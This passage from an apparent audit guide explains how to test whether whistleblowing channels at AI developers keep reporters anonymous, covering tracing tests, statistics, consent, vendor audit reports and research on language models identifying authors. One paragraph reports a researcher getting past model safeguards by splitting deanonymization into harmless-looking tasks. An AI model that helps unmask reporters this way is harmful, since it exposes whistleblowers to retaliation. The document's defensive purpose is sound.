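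**Random assignment.** The auditor draws lots to decide which device, network and channel each sender uses, and when. If volunteers chose for themselves, the cautious ones would use their own phones, and a tracer who knew them could take advantage of that. Six routes would cover the main differences:

- a company laptop in the office
- a company laptop at home, connected through the VPN
- a personal phone on the office Wi-Fi
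- a personal phone on mobile data
- a telephone call
- a company document attached to a web report

Five volunteers take each route. The auditor supplies the text of every report, so that nobody can be identified by their writing style. Volunteers also log back in on at least two later days to answer questions, as real reporters would.

Before any tracing starts, the auditor writes down who sent which test report and gives a sealed copy of the list to someone outside the developer. If a security firm does the tracing and an accounting firm signs the opinion, the accounting firm can keep the list. Nobody opens it until the tracing team has handed in its answers.

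The team should split into groups to test each observer's access separately, because a tracer who has seen when the reports arrived can't then play a network administrator who doesn't know. One group gets what the case manager and investigators see, including the reports and their times, and the other gets the network, device and telephone records. Each group writes down its guesses about who sent each report. The two groups then pool their records, as an executive who can instruct both departments could, and guess again. If neither group does better than chance on its own but together they correctly name 12 senders, the channel's anonymity depends on keeping the two sets of records apart. A third group can do the same with the vendor's records.

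**Time and tools.** Giving the team that tries to identify senders a fixed time for each stage, such as three working days, makes results comparable from year to year. A manager with a grudge might have months, so the auditor should also record when the team made each correct guess. If most came on the last afternoon, the team would probably have made more with a longer test. The team should have any AI tools that the company's own security staff could use.

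For each report, the team writes down the most likely senders, the probability it gives each one and the records it relied on. A correct name at 3 per cent is probably luck, but if the team gave it 80 per cent and cited a log entry that supports it, the auditor can repeat the trace and the developer can fix the flaw.

The auditor also needs to know that the team is competent. One way to check is to have an additional volunteer send a report from a laptop with ordinary logging switched on and no exclusion for the reporting form. If the team can't trace that report, its failure to trace the others is very weak evidence that the channel is anonymous.

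An insider can also use follow-up messages to find out who sent a report. 7ASecurity criticised SecureDrop's threat model for assuming that journalists always act in good faith. A rogue journalist could urge a source to continue the conversation on Signal, and the source cannot see which journalist is writing. A case manager could try the same. The auditor could approve the wording of a few such messages, let the team send them at the end of the test, and count the results separately, because they depend partly on how wary the volunteers are.

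### How many test reports are enough?

Suppose the team traces none of the reports. The channel might be safe, or the test might have been too small to find a fault. If each report has the same probability p of being traced, and the results are independent, the chance that n reports all escape is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

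p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Test reports, none traced | 95% upper bound on the tracing rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the auditor sends ten reports, a channel that exposes one user in ten would still pass about 35 per cent of the time. To meet the sample criterion suggested earlier, with its 10 per cent limit, the auditor would need to send at least 29 reports and have none traced. If the team traced one, the auditor would need 46 in total to stay under the same limit. Before sending more, though, the auditor should find out which record identified the sender and whether it would do so again.

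Some correct guesses will be luck. Suppose 20 volunteers send one report each, and the team knows their names but has no useful evidence. If it matches reports to people at random, each match has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, so it will get one right on average. It has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one right. Four or more correct matches would happen by luck only about 2 per cent of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a leak, even if the team couldn't explain how it made the matches.

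In the design with 40 volunteers and 30 reports, random guessing gives 0.75 correct names on average. If the auditor counted every correct name as a trace, a perfectly anonymous channel would fail slightly more than half of all such tests. The auditor and developer should therefore agree beforehand on what counts as a trace, for example a correct name that the team gave a probability above 10 per cent and supported with a record. The auditor should still compare the total number of correct names with chance, in case the team understates its confidence.

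The ten people who send nothing also keep the team from identifying a sender by elimination. If the team knew that every volunteer had sent exactly one report, it could trace 19 of the 20 reports and then infer who sent the last one. That inference would count against the channel, although nobody could make it with real reports.

### Why covering every route matters more than repetition

The formula assumes that each report is an independent trial, but reports sent in the same way depend on the same settings. If the office firewall excludes the form from its logs, it will do so for all 59 reports sent from office laptops, so those reports are closer to one trial than to 59. They also provide no evidence about reports sent from a personal phone on the office Wi-Fi, where a different device may keep the log.

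With a fixed number of test reports, the auditor learns more by covering every route than by repeating one. If a route always exposes the sender, a single report along it may be enough for a competent team to find the fault, but reports along other routes would not reveal it, however many the auditor sent.

Repeating the test helps when a fault affects only some people. Suppose one company laptop in three has a browser extension that records the pages its user visits. A single test report from a randomly chosen laptop would miss this two times out of three. If auditors sent eight reports from eight randomly chosen laptops, at least one would come from an affected laptop about 96 per cent of the time.

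Auditors also need to break the results down by route, because the overall rate doesn't show which routes expose the sender. Suppose the team traces five of 30 reports, or 17 per cent. If those five were the only reports sent from personal phones on the office Wi-Fi, the team traced everyone who used that route and nobody who used another. Employees need this breakdown to decide how to report a concern.

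Breaking down the results by route makes each figure less certain, though. If five reports are sent along one route and none is traced, the upper bound on the share that could be traced is 45 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring. Sending 59 reports along each of six routes would take 354 volunteers, and reports along the same route would still not be independent. It is more practical to inspect the settings that govern each route, across all the devices they apply to, and to send a few test reports to check that the settings work as described. The auditor would then rely mostly on the inspection and use the tracing test to check whether the inspection missed a record.

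Developers that use the same vendor are not fully independent, because a fault in the vendor's standard settings could affect many customers at once. Two vendors, NAVEX and Convercent, ran more than 90 per cent of the web forms in a random sample of 250 large US companies, according to *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018). A good result at one developer is useful evidence about the vendor's platform at another with the same settings, but not about the other developer's network.

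### What Soltes learned by contacting hotlines

Soltes drew that sample for a study of whether corporate hotlines work, published in a journal as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020). In 2017 he submitted four inquiries, on financial manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination, to nearly 250 companies, using web forms where he could and e-mail otherwise. He also called the telephone lines and followed the links to the web forms. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected line or a link that led to the wrong page. Once an inquiry arrived, more than 90 per cent of companies responded in a timely manner.

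The study tested whether people could reach a hotline and get an answer, not whether anyone could trace them, but it does contain some evidence about anonymity. Thirteen per cent of the companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, for example by telling people that they were "encouraged to identify" themselves. Soltes also came across two failures of anonymity by accident. At one company, an employee who answered the hotline told him that he had the wrong number, then realised her mistake and used caller ID to ring him back. Another company's "anonymous" e-mail hotline accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts.

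Those two cases do not show how common such failures are, because Soltes wasn't looking for them systematically. He was also an outsider, so he could not have discovered whether a company's firewall recorded its employees' visits. ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, pointed out in its account of the study that regulators and auditors don't usually check whether hotlines protect people's identities.

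He had also planned to submit inquiries by telephone, but gave up because the people who answered wrote down the same message so differently. One company's line cut him off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes. An auditor should therefore spread telephone reports over several days and operators, and allow for failed calls.

### The Singapore hoax

In 2021 a PhD student at the National University of Singapore sent companies invented allegations to compare how they responded. Susan Muck, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, told Compliance Week that one client received an anonymous e-mail on 4 June accusing a senior employee of insider trading. A client in another industry received an identical e-mail within hours. Carrie Penman of NAVEX estimated that 200 to 300 companies received the reports. Many people at first suspected a cyberattack.

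Two months later the student told the companies that the claims were fictitious and too vague to require an investigation. *Whistleblower Hoax* (Jenkins, 2021) quotes the message, which gave companies a month to withdraw their data from the study. By then the companies had spent the money. The university ended the study and promised not to use the data.

NAVEX's *Misinformation, Misrepresentation and Miscalculations* (2021) makes the critics' main argument, that a company may spend more time and money working out what a serious claim refers to when the claim gives few details. For example, if nobody knows which executive traded shares, investigators may look at all of them. NAVEX also lists harms to genuine reporters, including attention diverted from their cases and restricted access to online forms. NAVEX had itself advised the targeted companies to consider removing some public links to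 their forms until the matter was resolved.

Nobody has published the total cost. Compliance Week put a single call to outside lawyers at about $1,000 and a full investigation at tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars. Jenkins guessed that the companies together had easily spent hundreds of thousands, while NAVEX thought the total was probably in the millions. NAVEX sells hotlines and had spent weeks dealing with worried customers, so it isn't a neutral source, but the basic complaint that the companies paid for an experiment they had not agreed to is convincing.

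NAVEX accuses Soltes of using the same method. He replied in Compliance Week that an inquiry is "distinctly different" from a fabricated report accusing a particular person or group. His university's lawyers had worried about fraudulent misrepresentation, so he wrote about decisions that had not yet been made and used words such as "suppose". In one inquiry, he asked whether it would be acceptable for a city council member to use the company's parking lot for a school event.

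The distinction is real, but the study still cost companies money. Soltes quotes one company that replied to his question about delayed invoices by saying it had hired an outside forensics expert. He never told the companies about the study, so they could not work out how much it had cost them.

### Consent and stopping rules

Both researchers concealed their tests because they wanted to see how companies would react to a report they believed was real. A tracing test rarely needs deception. A firewall records a visit the same way whether or not the report is real, so the auditor can clearly mark every test report as a test. The case manager can then follow a script that includes the usual alerts, downloads and messages to investigators, which creates the same traces as a real report without an investigation.

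To learn whether managers would try to unmask a reporter, an auditor would need to send a test report that isn't marked as a test. That would test people's conduct, and the board should approve it separately, if at all.

The Singapore episode suggests that auditors should get consent before the test. The developer's board should agree to the dates, scope and budget. The vendor should agree too, so that it doesn't mistake 30 similar reports for an attack, but it must not change its settings for the test. Each volunteer should know which records the team will search and be free to leave at any time without giving a reason. The developer should promise in writing not to use those records for anything else. Otherwise, a volunteer could face questions about an unrelated website that appeared in the same log.

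Test reports should accuse nobody and describe nothing that would alarm someone who read them without the label marking them as tests. For example, a report could complain about an invented meeting room. It should not vaguely warn that a model is dangerous, because a conscientious investigator who saw only that sentence might feel obliged to act on it.

A test report's label can get lost when someone copies a paragraph into a chat, so the test also needs a contact whom staff can reach at any hour. This person has the case numbers of the test reports, but not the senders' names. Staff check with the contact before they hire a lawyer, question an employee or notify a regulator because of a possible test report. They must treat the report as genuine until the contact confirms that it is a test. Otherwise, they might ignore a real warning that arrives during the test.

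An employee who finds the copied form's address could also send a real report through it. The auditor should compare new case numbers with the contact's list every day and pass any unknown report to the real channel without showing it to the tracing team. If the team has already seen the report, the test should stop until the auditor has removed it and the related log entries. The test should also stop if anyone begins a real investigation because of a test report, or if a manager asks which employees have volunteered.

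After the test, the developer removes the test cases from its statistics to keep them out of the quarterly summary for directors. The auditor deletes the team's guesses and log extracts once the results are final. The developer should settle before the test whether it can publish those results. GlobaLeaks warns that many auditors may refuse to let a client publish the audit report, and that this has often wasted a project's money.

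## Can people recognise the reporter from what the report says?

In the tracing test, the auditor writes all the reports, so nobody can recognise a volunteer from the text. Real reporters describe what they saw in their own words, so readers may recognise them from details that only a few people knew or from their writing style.

### Small teams and large message archives

Anthropic's policy asks reporters for names, dates and places. Investigators need those details to check a claim, but each one also reduces the number of people who could have written the report. Suppose a developer with 1,200 employees receives a report that a team skipped part of a safety test. About 60 people work on such tests. The report mentions a meeting on a certain Tuesday, which nine of them attended, and quotes an error message from a log that only two of the nine had opened. A manager who knows the team has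 a 50 per cent chance of guessing who the reporter is, without looking at any network records.

Answers to follow-up questions can further reduce the number of people who could be the reporter. For example, the answer to "When did you open the log?" reveals something about the reporter, and an investigator can get the same evidence by asking "Where can we find the log?" An auditor can read the form's prompts and the case manager's standard messages and mark every question about the reporter's position instead of the event.

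Comparing writing styles requires other text by the people who might have written the report, and employers have plenty. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, lists text on an employer's computers among the material that can identify an author, and uses whistleblowing as an example. AI developers may have unusually large archives. A former OpenAI employee writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* that "everything, and I mean everything, runs on Slack", and recalls receiving about ten e-mails in total. A researcher could easily write thousands of messages in a year of working that way.

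The archive that OpenAI's reported leak-finding tool searches could serve for such comparisons too, although The Decoder doesn't mention any comparison of writing styles.

### How well language models identify authors

The experiment closest to a workplace report concerns peer review, in which scientists comment anonymously on one another's papers. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tried to link reviews to the reviewers' own papers. They took 298 signed reviews from an open-review publisher and removed names and other direct clues. For each review, their system searched a median of 414 candidate papers from the same research area, along with the replies that each paper's authors had written to their reviewers. It scored the candidates on content and style, then had a language model re-rank the top 20.

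The system ranked the right paper first for 34.6 per cent of reviews, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. When GPT-6 Astra did the re-ranking, the figure rose to 56.4 per cent, and processing all 298 reviews cost $143. Because the system always ranked some paper first, even this better version pointed to the wrong paper for 43.6 per cent of reviews. A correct match also points to everyone who wrote the paper, which may be several people.

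Content did more than style to identify the reviewers. Wang and Luo masked technical terms, numbers and citations and compared only habits such as punctuation and the use of small words. The right paper then ranked in the top ten for 19.5 per cent of reviews, compared with 5.3 per cent by chance and 63.4 per cent with the full system.

Other researchers have tried to identify people from interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the scientists. They judged that their agent had named nine correctly and two wrongly, but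 they could not fully verify the matches.

Those rates come from interviews with scientists who had described particular projects. Across all 1,250 interviews, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) found verified matches for only 43, or 3.4 per cent. A safety report is more like the scientists' interviews, because it usually describes a particular piece of work.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check the true names, so Wen and Li also created 822 fictitious interviews from public facts about real people. The five best set-ups identified the person behind 47 to 48 per cent of these interviews. When the six strongest models with web search gave a name with high confidence, it was correct 89 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An employer who acted only on high-confidence answers would therefore make few mistakes, at least when as much public information was available about the employees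 as about the people in this test.

Studies that concentrate on writing style give widely varying results, depending on the number of candidates and the text available for comparison:

- Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *AuthBench*, searched about 21,800 texts for others by the same author. The best model put one in its top five for 25.8 per cent of queries.
- *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method that picked the right author about 85 per cent of the time from ten candidates, using film reviews and blogs.
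- In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), models had only the candidates' names and no samples of their writing. The best was right 43.3 per cent of the time with three candidates and 8.0 per cent with 15, barely better than chance.

### Do these results apply to a short workplace report?

A report usually contains much less text than an online profile. In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and used an automated system to match them. When set so that 90 per cent of its matches were correct, the system found 3.1 per cent of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A 150-word report may offer only one or two such clues, but they can reveal far more than a film does if they refer to something few people have seen, such as a log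 that only two people have opened.

An employer would also have to compare a formal report with casual chat messages. In *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) built a system that matches different kinds of text by author. On two benchmarks, the share of texts for which it ranked the right author in the top eight was 22.3 and 34.4 percentage points higher than the previous best. *Separating Style from Substance* (2024) used test data from the same US research programme and reports that every text in that data had at least 350 words. It is unclear how well such a system would work on a report half that length. Nearly all the texts in Huang and colleagues' collection are shorter than about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), which may partly explain their lower success rate.

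In other respects the employer has an easier task, because a manager can begin with the nine people at a meeting, while the researchers had to search the web or thousands of profiles. Working for a large company may not protect a reporter much. When Lermen and colleagues increased the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of users they identified at 90 per cent precision fell only from 68.3 to 55.2 per cent.

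People are unlikely to identify one employee out of 1,200 from the writing style of a short report alone. They could more plausibly use style to tell which of two employees wrote it, if nobody else knew the facts it contains.

Wrong matches become more common if the real author may not be among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let q be the probability that the reporter is on the list. If so, the tool gives the right name with probability a and a wrong name with probability b. If the reporter isn't on the list, the tool names someone anyway with probability c. The share of its names that are right is:

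qa / (qa + qb + (1 − q)c)

Suppose a search picks the reporter 40 per cent of the time and the wrong person 10 per cent of the time when the reporter is on the list, and picks someone 30 per cent of the time when the reporter is not. If the reporter is certainly on the list, 80 per cent of the names it produces are right. If a manager searches only one team's messages and there is an even chance that the reporter works elsewhere, the share falls to 50 per cent, and all of the wrong names belong to team members who did not make the report.

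A developer can't count on AI models refusing to help identify a reporter. Claude Opus 5.5 declined 9.2 per cent of the comparisons that Wang and Luo requested, and Li got around safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, correct identifications fell from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching. If investigators use an internal AI tool on reports, an auditor should therefore check which documents it retrieves as well as what it answers.

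### Does paraphrasing help?

Paraphrasing hides an author's style much better than it hides their knowledge. Wang and Luo had an AI model rewrite their reviews, first lightly, to improve the grammar, and then heavily, into neutral academic English. The last two columns of the table show the average amount of information the text gave about its author.

| Version | Right paper ranked first | Right paper in top ten | Information from content | Information from style |
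|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6% | 63.4% | 1.12 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Light rewrite | 22.1% | 56.7% | 1.12 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Heavy rewrite | 20.5% | 49.7% | 1.09 bits | 0.17 bits |

Heavy rewriting of the reviews removed more than half of the identifying information in their style but almost none in their content. The researchers did not adapt their system to the rewritten reviews, so somebody who expected paraphrasing might be better at identifying who wrote them.

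Tools built to disguise an author can be even less effective. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) reports a test on workplace e-mails by seven people at Enron. A simple classifier scored 0.825 at identifying who wrote each e-mail, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.143. It still scored 0.816 after one tool rewrote the e-mails and 0.737 after another did.

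Removing names isn't enough to hide who wrote a report. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, warn against judging a method only by whether explicit identifiers remain. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an AI agent had already identified. After standard software had removed names and similar identifiers, three AI models with web search still identified between 26 and 40 of them. A broader rewrite, which also made unusual details more general, reduced that to between zero and seven and kept about three quarters of the information the researchers wanted to preserve.

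Rewriting might help a reporting channel less, because a colleague may still recognise an event that no web search would find. Investigators may also need the details that rewriting removes. Replacing "on 14 March" with "in the spring" hides who attended a meeting, but it may also stop an investigator from finding the minutes. Replacing details with false ones halved the models' average accuracy in Wen and Li's study, but in a real report it would be worse than removing them, because it would mislead investigators.

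Reporters are better protected if they leave out the date themselves, because then nobody at the company sees it. If the case manager removes it later, that protects the reporter only from people who receive the edited copy. The form should therefore explain, before anyone starts writing, which details could reveal the writer. A reporter who wants an AI model to paraphrase the text should use one that the employer doesn't run.

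### Testing whether readers recognise the writer

An auditor can measure these risks with a content test, in which people who know the organisation read reports and try to name the writers. Nobody appears to have tried this on a reporting channel, but an auditor can take most of the design from the experiments on interviews and the UK census office's intruder test.

The reports should be based on real events. If the auditor makes up an event, no employee has inside knowledge of it, so the test measures only whether people can recognise the writer's style. Wen and Li avoided this by building their fictitious interviews from real facts. Volunteers could write about real but harmless events at work, such as a data job that ran twice because nobody had updated a spreadsheet. The auditor could also use past reports if their writers agree, but those who agree may be the ones with the least to fear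 from exposure.

Suppose 24 volunteers, six from each of four teams, write one report each. The auditor makes two further versions of every report: a paraphrase that keeps all the facts, and a generalised version that replaces exact dates, places and job titles with broader descriptions. A reader who has seen one version would recognise the next, so each reader should see each report only once. With three readers, the auditor can arrange the versions like this, with two volunteers from each team in every set of eight:

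| Reader | Reports 1–8 | Reports 9–16 | Reports 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Paraphrased | Generalised |
| B | Paraphrased | Generalised | Original |
| C | Generalised | Original | Paraphrased |

The readers get the list of 24 volunteers. As in the tracing test, they give probabilities and reasons for their guesses. They work separately, so that one confident reader doesn't persuade the others. Former managers or colleagues from neighbouring teams are better readers than the volunteers' current managers, who would learn how their own staff write complaints. The auditor also shouldn't tell readers which guesses were right.

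A reader who guesses at random will name one of the 24 writers correctly on average, and one who recognises only the team will name four. Suppose the readers name 11 writers correctly from the originals, ten from the paraphrases and five from the generalised versions. That would suggest that readers recognised the writers by the details, that style mattered little, and that the generalised versions revealed not much more than the team. With so few reports, even the drop from 11 to five could be luck, so the auditor should also read the reasons readers give for their guesses. If a reader writes "Only one person was on call that night", for example, the form could warn reporters about including that kind of detail.

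An auditor who counts only first guesses will miss readers who narrow the field to two people and put the right one second. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) uses a score that gives partial credit for such near misses. The right author earns 1 point in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third and so on, and the researchers divide the average by what random ranking would earn. With 24 candidates, random ranking earns about 0.16, so readers who average 0.48 do three times as well as chance. The auditor should also report the percentage of first guesses that were right, because in a small team even chance-level guessing leaves the writer exposed.

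The auditor should separately list colleagues whom readers wrongly named with high confidence, because those colleagues would have come under suspicion. Adding readers shows whether one reader was unusually perceptive, but it doesn't replace adding reports. If five readers all recognise the writer of the same distinctive report, they have still identified only one writer.

An AI model can then attempt the same task by comparing the reports with a sample of each volunteer's workplace messages. The auditor should use messages only from volunteers who have agreed to this, run the model outside the developer's systems, and delete the messages afterwards. Finally, an investigator should read the generalised reports and identify which still contain enough information to start an inquiry. Otherwise, a developer could pass the test with reports too vague to be useful.

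### Asking people whether anyone guessed

The content test shows whether readers can recognise a writer, but the auditor has to interview people at the company to find out whether anyone has tried to identify one. The auditor should choose interviewees without drawing attention to real cases, and ask all managers the same questions so that nobody learns which teams were the subject of a report.

| Whom to ask | What they may know | Main weakness |
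|---|---|---|
| Past reporters who volunteer | Whether anyone hinted, confronted them or treated them differently | They may not know that someone identified them |
| Investigators | Whether they formed a view about the writer, and from which details | They have a reason to deny it |
| Managers of teams that were the subject of reports | Whether people in the team speculated | The question may start the speculation again |
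| Staff representatives | What employees have told them in confidence | Their accounts are second-hand and lean towards bad experiences |

Staff representatives may know more than the table suggests. *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a research review from the anti-corruption centre U4, notes that union representatives may receive reports or make them on a member's behalf. If a developer has no union, the auditor could ask anyone else staff take complaints to.

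Neutral questions ask about behaviour without implying that it was wrong:

- Did people speculate about who had sent an anonymous report?
- What did they rely on?
- Did anyone ask you to help find out?
- Did anyone begin to treat a colleague differently?

The interviewer should not ask whom people suspected, because the answer would put a name in the notes. If someone starts to name someone, the interviewer should interrupt. "You didn't try to find out who it was, did you?" is a poor question because it makes the safe answer obvious.

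If nobody talks about who filed a report, that is weak evidence that nobody guessed. A manager who recognises the reporter may tell no one and give that person a worse performance review months later. Gossip is also hard to interpret, because a whole team may agree on the wrong person, who then suffers in the reporter's place. An auditor shouldn't know the reporter's name, so they can't tell whether the team guessed correctly.

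Once a reporter's name has come out, colleagues may wrongly believe they knew all along. The auditor can ask what they said or did at the time, and whether a dated message or note supports it. People may also distrust an interviewer paid by their employer, so the auditor should explain who will read the interview notes and offer to talk away from the office and off company systems.

### What surveys can add

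No one seems to have published a figure for how often colleagues or managers identify anonymous reporters. The closest surveys measure what happens to people afterwards. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* compares 1992 and 2010 surveys of federal employees. In both, about a third of those who felt that others had identified them as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. The figure isn't specific to anonymous reports, and it doesn't show how many reporters stayed hidden.

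*Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes an older survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct. The survey found that people who reported anonymously and were later identified may be more likely to face retaliation than those who complained openly. But only about 8 per cent of the respondents, roughly 39 people, said they had experienced any retaliation, so the comparison rests on very few cases.

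Companies' own surveys often don't ask whether anyone worked out who had made a report. U4 describes staff surveys as a way for organisations to assess their systems, and lists indicators such as the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they take, but none of these covers whether reporters were identified. Asking employees whether they trust the channel wouldn't show this either. In online experiments in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015), participants believed that online systems protected anonymity better than telephone hotlines or open-door policies. This belief helps predict which channel people will choose, but it isn't evidence that the online system keeps them anonymous.

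No study seems to have compared interviews with confidential surveys on this subject. A survey can reach the whole staff without anyone having to face an interviewer, but auditors can't use it to follow up a vague answer. The survey should use tick boxes, because a free-text answer can identify its writer in the same ways as a report. Auditors should also not ask people whether they have ever reported anonymously, since anyone who traced the responses would have a list of reporters.

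A method called randomised response offers more protection. The auditor asks, for example, "In the past year, did you hear anyone name a colleague as the person behind an anonymous report?" Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. A "yes" then reveals little about the person who gave it. If 180 of 300 employees answer "yes", about 150 of them did so because they tossed heads. The other 30 come from the roughly 150 who tossed tails, so about 20 per cent of staff have probably heard such talk. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points, against about five for a direct question, so the method suits a large company better than a small team.

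## What do a vendor's certificates and audit reports prove?

An auditor can search the developer's own logs, but the reporting platform usually belongs to a vendor with thousands of other customers. Few vendors would let every customer's auditor into their systems. Instead, they send certificates and audit reports, often from firms that examined the vendor for another purpose. These can save an auditor a lot of work checking encryption, backups and staff vetting, but they seldom show whether anyone can identify a reporter.

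| Document | What someone checked | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the vendor manages information security in the way an international standard requires | Which data the vendor logs, and for how long |
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | Whether the vendor had designed suitable safeguards on one date | Whether anyone followed them |
| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | Whether the safeguards also worked over a period, often a year | Anything the vendor never promised its customers |
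| Penetration test summary | Whether testers could break in | What people with authorised access can see |
| Code-of-conduct verification | Whether the vendor's answers satisfy a published code | Whether the answers are true, if nobody tested them |

A vendor could do well in all of these checks and still keep a list of reporters' IP addresses, because security standards generally favour logging. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report*, a SOC 2 report on the platform where METR runs AI evaluations, describes monitoring logs that record the source IP address, username and time. METR also keeps logs from its antivirus software for at least a year. These settings are sensible for a system that holds AI companies' secrets, but on a reporting platform they could create a record of everyone who opened the form.

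### How to read a SOC 2 report

Accountants write SOC 2 reports under standards set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Vendors normally show these reports only to customers, but a few are public. Schellman's *SOC 2 Report for OneTrust Platform* is useful to practise on because OneTrust used to own Convercent, one of the two vendors that ran most of the web forms in Soltes's sample.

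The auditor should first check that the vendor's report covers the reporting product by looking for it in the description of the system. In Schellman's report on OneTrust, the description doesn't mention a hotline product, and the only ethics product it lists checks the background of business partners. OneTrust sold its hotline product, Convercent, to another vendor, EQS Group, in December 2024, two months into the period that Schellman examined. A developer that used Convercent could have filed the report as evidence about its hotline without noticing that the report covered other software.

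A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Schellman examined OneTrust on security, availability and confidentiality. OneTrust's confidentiality commitment is to protect its customers' confidential information, and the customer of a reporting platform is the employer. A vendor that gave an employer a reporter's IP address on request might not break any such commitment. The privacy category is more useful because it deals with how a company collects, keeps and discloses personal data. But the accountants still judge the vendor against its own objectives, so the auditor should check whether these include hiding reporters' identities from the employer.

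An audit report may exclude the vendor's subcontractors. OneTrust runs its platform on Microsoft Azure, which also manages its databases. Schellman's audit of OneTrust did not examine Microsoft, and its opinion holds only if Microsoft's safeguards also worked. If the audit report for a reporting channel's vendor has a similar exclusion, an auditor testing the channel also needs evidence from the hosting company, because that company may keep its own connection records.

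**Customer controls.** Some safeguards work only if the customer takes certain steps, such as telling the vendor when a case manager leaves. SOC 2 reports list these steps, and the auditor should check that the developer takes each one. OneTrust's report lists none.

The most useful part of the report is a table that lists each safeguard, how Schellman tested it and what it found. One entry concerns OneTrust's own staff, who have "an anonymous communication channel" for reporting security problems and fraud. Schellman inspected the whistleblower policy and the channel on the company's website, and noted no exceptions. That is reasonable evidence that the channel exists, but Schellman did not test whether it hides anyone's identity, though a reader who saw only the result might think it had.

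In the one exception, a new employee among the 25 sampled had missed security training, which has little bearing on anonymity. Even if accountants find no failures in 25 randomly chosen items, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 11 per cent, by the same formula as for test reports.

Schellman's report covers 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. An auditor working in December 2026 would have no evidence for the past 14 months and should ask for the next report. METR's report is a Type 1, so it describes the design of METR's safeguards on a single day, 1 August 2025. It contains no tests of whether the safeguards worked throughout a period, which auditors call operating effectiveness.

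SOC 2 reports also restrict who may rely on them. Schellman's list includes OneTrust's customers and the practitioners who work for them, which would cover an auditor hired by a customer, but it doesn't include the customer's employees. So even if a reporting vendor's SOC 2 report did test anonymity, the employees whose jobs depended on the result might not be entitled to rely on it.

### The platform behind OpenAI's Integrity Line

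The outside platform that OpenAI's policy links to, Integrity Line, is made by EQS Group, a compliance software company based in Munich. According to EQS Group's *Give your people a safe way to speak up*, the platform keeps only the report itself, with no IP address, traceable metadata or device fingerprint (a set of technical details that can be used to recognise a particular phone or computer). The company calls this "zero-tracking architecture".

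OpenAI's promise about metadata is weaker, because it would hold even if EQS kept some metadata and refused to share it. An auditor who could confirm EQS's stronger claim would also confirm most of OpenAI's, at least for records held by EQS.

SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026) is the most recent public check on EQS. It dates from August, is valid for a year, and covers Integrity Line and four other EQS products. SCOPE Europe monitors compliance with the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which applies European data protection law to cloud services.

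SCOPE Europe worked from documents and interviews. EQS explained in writing how it met each requirement of the code and confirmed that nothing material had changed since the previous year. SCOPE Europe then examined some requirements more closely by asking follow-up questions and taking samples. For IT security, EQS pointed to its ISO 27001 certificate. SCOPE Europe checked the certificate and its references but did no "further in-depth checks" because it considered the certificate sufficient. It lists one security requirement among those it examined closely but published no separate finding on it.

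The findings deal with subcontractors, data transfers abroad, people's requests to see their own data, customers' audit rights, staff confidentiality and the wiping of old storage media. They do not mention reporters' IP addresses or other metadata, so the verification provides no real support for the claim about zero tracking. SCOPE Europe was applying a code written for all kinds of cloud services. It awarded the second of three levels of compliance, which means that outside certificates support part of the evidence and the rest comes from EQS.

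The verification may not cover OpenAI's data either. The service description, which EQS supplied, mentions Amazon's cloud in the EU and private clouds in Germany, France and Switzerland. EQS Group also lets customers store data in North America or the Asia-Pacific region. The auditor should ask which region OpenAI chose, and whether the verification and the ISO certificate cover it.

A report by the accounting firm PwC could be more useful. EQS Group's *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline* mentions that PwC audited the platform's data protection under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than financial accounts. The audit had two parts, Type I and Type II, which normally correspond to the two types of SOC 2 report. EQS doesn't give the audit's date or scope. The code requires SCOPE Europe to name every outside audit it took into account, and SCOPE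 Europe names only the ISO certificate, so PwC's work apparently played no part in the verification. An auditor should ask for the PwC report and check whether it includes any test of what the platform logs.

### What the firewall records

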